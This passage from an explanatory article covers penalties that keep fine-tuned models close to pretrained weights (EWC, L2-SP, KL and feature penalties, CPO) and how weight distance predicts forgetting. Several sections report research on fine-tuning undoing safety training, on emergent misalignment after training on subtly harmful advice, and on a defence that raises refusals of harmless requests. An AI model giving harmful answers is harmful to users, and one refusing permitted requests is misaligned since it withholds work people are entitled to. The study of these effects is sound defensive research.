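| Sentiment | 6.2%, 95.4% | 1.6%, 92.2% | 0.7%, 94.4% |
| Code | 46.4%, 20.7% | 8.7%, 8.5% | 0.5%, 18.9% |

EWC preserved some of the safety training, but the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths, and its code score fell by more than half. Replay preserved safety better in all three tasks and reduced the code score less.

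The ordinary runs used LoRA with a decay coefficient of 0.1, but they provide little evidence of what a strong pull towards the pretrained weights would do. The maths run had about 3,000 steps and a learning rate of at most 0.00005, so decoupled decay could have shrunk the LoRA update BA by no more than about 3% over the whole run.

Lisa, a method that combines a penalty on weight changes with extra safety data, did much better. When 10% of the examples in the maths dataset were harmful, harmful requests succeeded 1.8% of the time with Lisa, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa also made the model refuse 18% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 1.3%. Because Lisa also trains on safety examples, its results don't show how much the penalty contributes.

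*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that limiting weight changes can't preserve safety by itself, because a layer with unchanged weights still gives a different output if its input changes. For a fixed prompt, however, that input can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. The argument is therefore stronger against limits on single layers than against a penalty that pulls the whole network toward its pretrained weights. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared penalties on outputs and internal features with other safeguards, and got the best overall results by mixing carefully selected general examples into the training data.

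### When the pull helps and when it gets in the way

A strong penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights θ₀ is most useful when the pretrained model already behaves well and the new data is scarce or doesn't cover the behaviour worth keeping. The penalty makes fine-tuning harder when the goal is to correct the pretrained model.

The two-feature network shows both cases. As before, suppose that the proxy is missing from 2% of the training examples. The table gives the network's output on those examples, where the correct output is 1:

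| λ | Pull towards zero | Pull towards a model that uses the intended feature | Pull towards a model that uses the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.15 |

Even a strong pull toward the pretrained weights does no harm if the pretrained model uses the intended feature. If the model uses the proxy, a strong pull blocks the correction slightly more than ordinary decay does. More correcting examples can overcome this. With λ = 0.1, raising their share from 2% to 20% increases the output from 0.15 to 0.64.

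Weighting the penalty by importance, as EWC does, can make a fault harder to correct, because it protects whatever the old predictions depend on, even if the designers didn't intend that dependence. If the old data contain only examples where both features are present, the proxy's weight is nine times as important as the other, because the proxy's value is three times as large. With λ = 0.01 and 2% correcting examples, replacing the uniform penalty with λ(w₁² + 9(w₂ − 1/3)²) lowers the output from 0.64 to 0.50.

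A similar limit applies to adapters trained with the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where A and B are the matrices whose product is the weight update. Kim and colleagues show that at the global minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the update's nuclear norm is at most L(θ₀)/λ, where L(θ₀) is the pretrained model's loss on the new data. A model that already scores well on those data can therefore change very little, even if its good score comes from a proxy.

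For a model that goes through several stages of training, the choice of θ₀ matters as much as the strength of the pull. Alssum and colleagues used the weights from after safety training as their reference. Pulling the model towards its weights from before safety training would work against the refusals it had just learned. The model may already tend to revert to its earlier behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes Ji and colleagues' theory that the volume of pretraining data makes models resist safety training and drift back towards their pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs them.

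## Does staying close in weights keep behaviour close?

L2-SP and weight decay on adapters both keep a fine-tuned model's weights near the pretrained ones. Designers usually want the model's behaviour to stay the same except where the new task requires a change. A small enough change in the weights guarantees similar behaviour, but it can need to be far smaller than the changes fine-tuning makes. For larger changes, the distance the weights have moved is a weak guide to how much the behaviour has changed.

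### Long moves and short moves

Changing a ReLU neuron's weights from (1, 6) to (6, 1) moves them a distance of √50, or about 7.07, without changing the function.

A small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input of 0 and a bias of 0.01, and the next layer multiplies its output by 1,000. The network then outputs 1,000 × max(0, 0.01) = 10. Lowering the bias by just 0.02, to −0.01, changes the network's output to 0. In language models, small weight changes can undo safety training.

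### A local formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of how much these probabilities have changed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the new model gives it q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/q(y)), summed over all answers y.

The KL divergence between two models is zero only when they give every answer the same probability. If the old model gives two answers 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.51 with the old model first (forward KL) and 0.37 with the new model first (reverse KL).

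For a small change Δ in the weights, the forward KL, averaged over a chosen set of inputs, is approximately

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

The formula has no first-order term because KL is at its minimum, zero, when Δ = 0. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly KL curves upwards in each direction. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for models that generate text one token at a time. To calculate F, they take the gradient of the log-probability of each token that the old model might produce, multiply it by its own transpose, and average the results.

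Suppose F is diagonal, with entries 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by 1 gives ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. The second move is ten times as long but changes the model's behaviour one hundredth as much.

EWC, the importance-weighted penalty, uses this formula with only the diagonal entries of F, which ignores interactions between weights. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, all four entries of F might equal 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 then leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 gives a KL of about 2. The diagonal version gives 1 in both cases.

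Even the full formula can fail for larger weight changes. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single weight. At θ = 10 it refuses 99.995% of the time, and F is only 0.000045 because a small change in θ barely affects that probability. If θ falls to 0, the model refuses only half the time. The formula gives a KL of 0.0023, but the true value is 0.69, about 300 times as large. A switched-off ReLU is a more extreme case. At a bias of −0.01 the neuron's gradient is zero, so the bias's entry in F is also zero, but raising the bias to 0.01 changes the output from 0 to 10.

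### A worst-case guarantee

A Lipschitz bound also holds for larger moves. It states that, for all weights and inputs within a given range,

‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖ ≤ K·‖θ − θ′‖,

where K is the Lipschitz constant. In the bias example K is 1,000, so a move of 0.02 can change the output by at most 20, and it actually changes it by 10.

The guarantee covers every input in the range, including rare ones that testing would miss. But it's often too loose to be useful. In the example, the bound guarantees that the output stays within 0.1 of its old value only if the bias moves by no more than 0.0001. K can also grow exponentially with depth. If ten weights in a row all equal 2 and the input is 1, a small change to any one of them changes the output by 512 times as much.

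### Measuring function distance

Function distance directly compares the outputs of two networks, f and g. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) defines its square as the average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over inputs x from the data. The distance therefore depends on the inputs chosen. For example, the functions 6·max(0, x) and 6x are zero distance apart on positive inputs. If the inputs are 1 and −1 equally often, the squared differences are 0 and 36, so the distance is √18, or about 4.2.

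In one experiment, a small image classifier was trained from three random starting points on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three sets of weights started far apart and moved further apart, but the functions they computed were nearly the same at the start and changed in much the same way early in training before separating.

The ratio of change in the function to change in the weights varied within a single run. A move of a given size in the weights usually changed the function more early in training than later, and the ratio levelled off at about the time the test error stopped improving. For most of training, epochs in which the weights moved further tended to change the function less. The classifier used batch normalisation and weight decay, which affect the size of the steps, but the ratio also changed without them.

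Benjamin and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to estimate function distance to within a few percent. But function distance is an average over inputs, so a sample that small can miss rare changes. If a model's behaviour has changed on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 300 inputs has a 97% chance of containing none of the affected inputs.

*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, for networks trained on images of handwritten digits, outputs on digit images weren't enough to determine the weights, but outputs on random inputs were. Some weight changes can therefore leave a network's outputs on digits the same but alter its outputs on unfamiliar kinds of input.

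### Penalising changes in outputs or features

Fine-tuning can penalise changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. An output penalty adds to the loss λ times the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, while a feature penalty adds λ times the squared distance between their internal activations. Neither requires an estimate of which weights matter, but each constrains the model only on the inputs used to compute it during training.

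In the earlier two-feature network, the pretrained weights of 1 and 0 use only the intended feature, and weights of 0 and 1/3 use only the proxy. Both give an output of 1 on the ambiguous examples, so an output penalty on those examples is zero after a switch from the first to the second. A feature penalty is also zero, because the features haven't changed. L2-SP with λ = 1 penalises the switch by 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11. On a new input that has the intended feature but not the proxy, the switch lowers the output from 1 to 0.

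So if training also used ordinary weight decay, an output penalty on ambiguous examples wouldn't stop the weights from drifting towards the proxy. To prevent this, the penalty would have to cover inputs where the two features disagree.

In practice, an output penalty can also affect behaviour on inputs that it doesn't cover. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on subtly harmful answers in one domain, such as bad medical advice. This often causes emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They computed both penalties on the fine-tuning data alone, then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions:

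| Fine-tuning data | No penalty | Output penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% |

The output penalty reduced general misalignment by at least 90% in every domain. This may be partly because the model learned less from the data, since harmful answers within the trained domain also fell, by 31% to 62%. The feature penalty had almost no effect, but these are single runs and both methods were very sensitive to λ, so a different setting might have worked better.

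The output penalty also blocked some harmless learning. One task changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with changed symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the output penalty reached 0% or 1%. We'd expect this when the original model assigns very low probability to the correct answers. On questions in Faroese, though, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 45% with it and 42% without.

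A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights could even favour general misalignment over misalignment in a single domain. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment requires a smaller weight change. If so, the penalty favours it when both kinds fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

### Which distance predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared many distances. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When the image showed an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many different functions solved the new task perfectly.

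They varied the training method and its settings, then fitted a curve relating forgetting to each distance. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Distance between the old and new models | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
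| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| L2 distance between internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

KL predicted forgetting far better than any of the measures of weight change tested, though these didn't include the plain L2 distance that L2-SP penalises. But another measure of output change, the L2 distance between output probabilities, did no better than some of the weight distances. The Fisher-weighted distance may have done badly because it approximates KL only for small weight changes, and fine-tuning moved the weights too far.

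The result is surprising because KL was measured on digits and forgetting on clothing. To check that KL wasn't just a side effect, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network's output probabilities least and trained it on those. It then forgot less than with any other method they tried.

They use the same idea to explain why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from an outside source. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. In a simplified setting, they prove that it converges to whichever always-correct model has the smallest reverse KL from the original. Here, that model gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third, for a reverse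 KL of 0.11. If the outside source always answers B, supervised fine-tuning moves all the probability to B, for a reverse KL of 1.20.

In language models the relationship between KL and forgetting is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for a model with 3 billion weights. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several models, tasks and training methods, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. When they trained a small Llama model on general knowledge, one kind of supervised fine-tuning gave a KL of 39 and lowered accuracy on other tasks by 35 points, while another gave a higher KL of 48 but lowered accuracy by 29 points.

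*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that on one dataset, KL on the new task has a moderate positive correlation with forgetting, but on another the correlation is often negative. There are only six results for each combination of model and task. KL on the new task therefore seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting, but not a reliable one for every model and dataset.

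### Changing few weights

Counting how many weights have changed is an even less reliable measure. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and had almost full rank, unlike updates from low-rank adapters.

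Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, which Shenfeld and colleagues trace to rounding. Developers often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so an update less than half that size is rounded away. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed the same. This suggests that leaving most weights alone isn't how reinforcement learning preserves old abilities.

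The rounding explanation is compatible with another finding by Mukherjee and colleagues, that the number of weights that change depends more on the training data than on the method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, probably because answers to which the model already assigns high probability require only small updates. A KL penalty had almost no effect on the share of unchanged weights, which was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

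### Protecting behaviour on old tasks

A KL penalty on the new task's inputs may not reduce forgetting, even if KL on those inputs predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without such a penalty and found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in most cases. Training on the model's own recent answers reduced forgetting instead. Supervised fine-tuning gained much of the same benefit when the researchers generated new training answers from the current model at the start of each epoch.

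Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty should instead use inputs from the old tasks. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B·√(H·KL/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and KL is the average forward KL per token on that task. This is a real guarantee, but a demanding one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a KL of at most 0.00002 per token.

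Such a penalty requires inputs from the old tasks, but a small sample may be enough. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They stored 1,024 old examples and penalised changes in the network's outputs on them. This preserved performance on the first task better than EWC or ordinary retraining on the same examples. Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to a weight more if that weight did more to reduce the earlier loss, did better still.

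A language model can also generate its own substitute for old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on old examples led to the least forgetting of the methods tested, whether the examples were real or written by the model before fine-tuning. Self-generated examples would probably protect common behaviour better than rare behaviour, since the model may rarely write prompts that trigger an unusual but important response.

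Where no old data are available, a weight penalty can still work if it protects the right weights. Luo and colleagues' method, continual policy optimization (CPO), assumes that the weights that moved most during earlier tasks are the ones those tasks depend on, and penalises further changes to them. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on five visual reasoning tasks in turn:

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
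|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a newer method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| CPO, protecting random weights | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| CPO, penalising squared changes | 69.7% | 57.4% |

The KL penalty on the new task helped somewhat in this model, but Luo and colleagues didn't find a consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tested. CPO worked much better and kept the KL on old tasks lower than GSPO did.

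Most of CPO's advantage disappeared when it protected random weights or penalised squared changes instead of absolute ones. A squared penalty is very small for small changes, so many protected weights can each move slightly. Luo and colleagues suggest that these small changes together cause forgetting. An absolute penalty keeps most of the protected weights almost unchanged.
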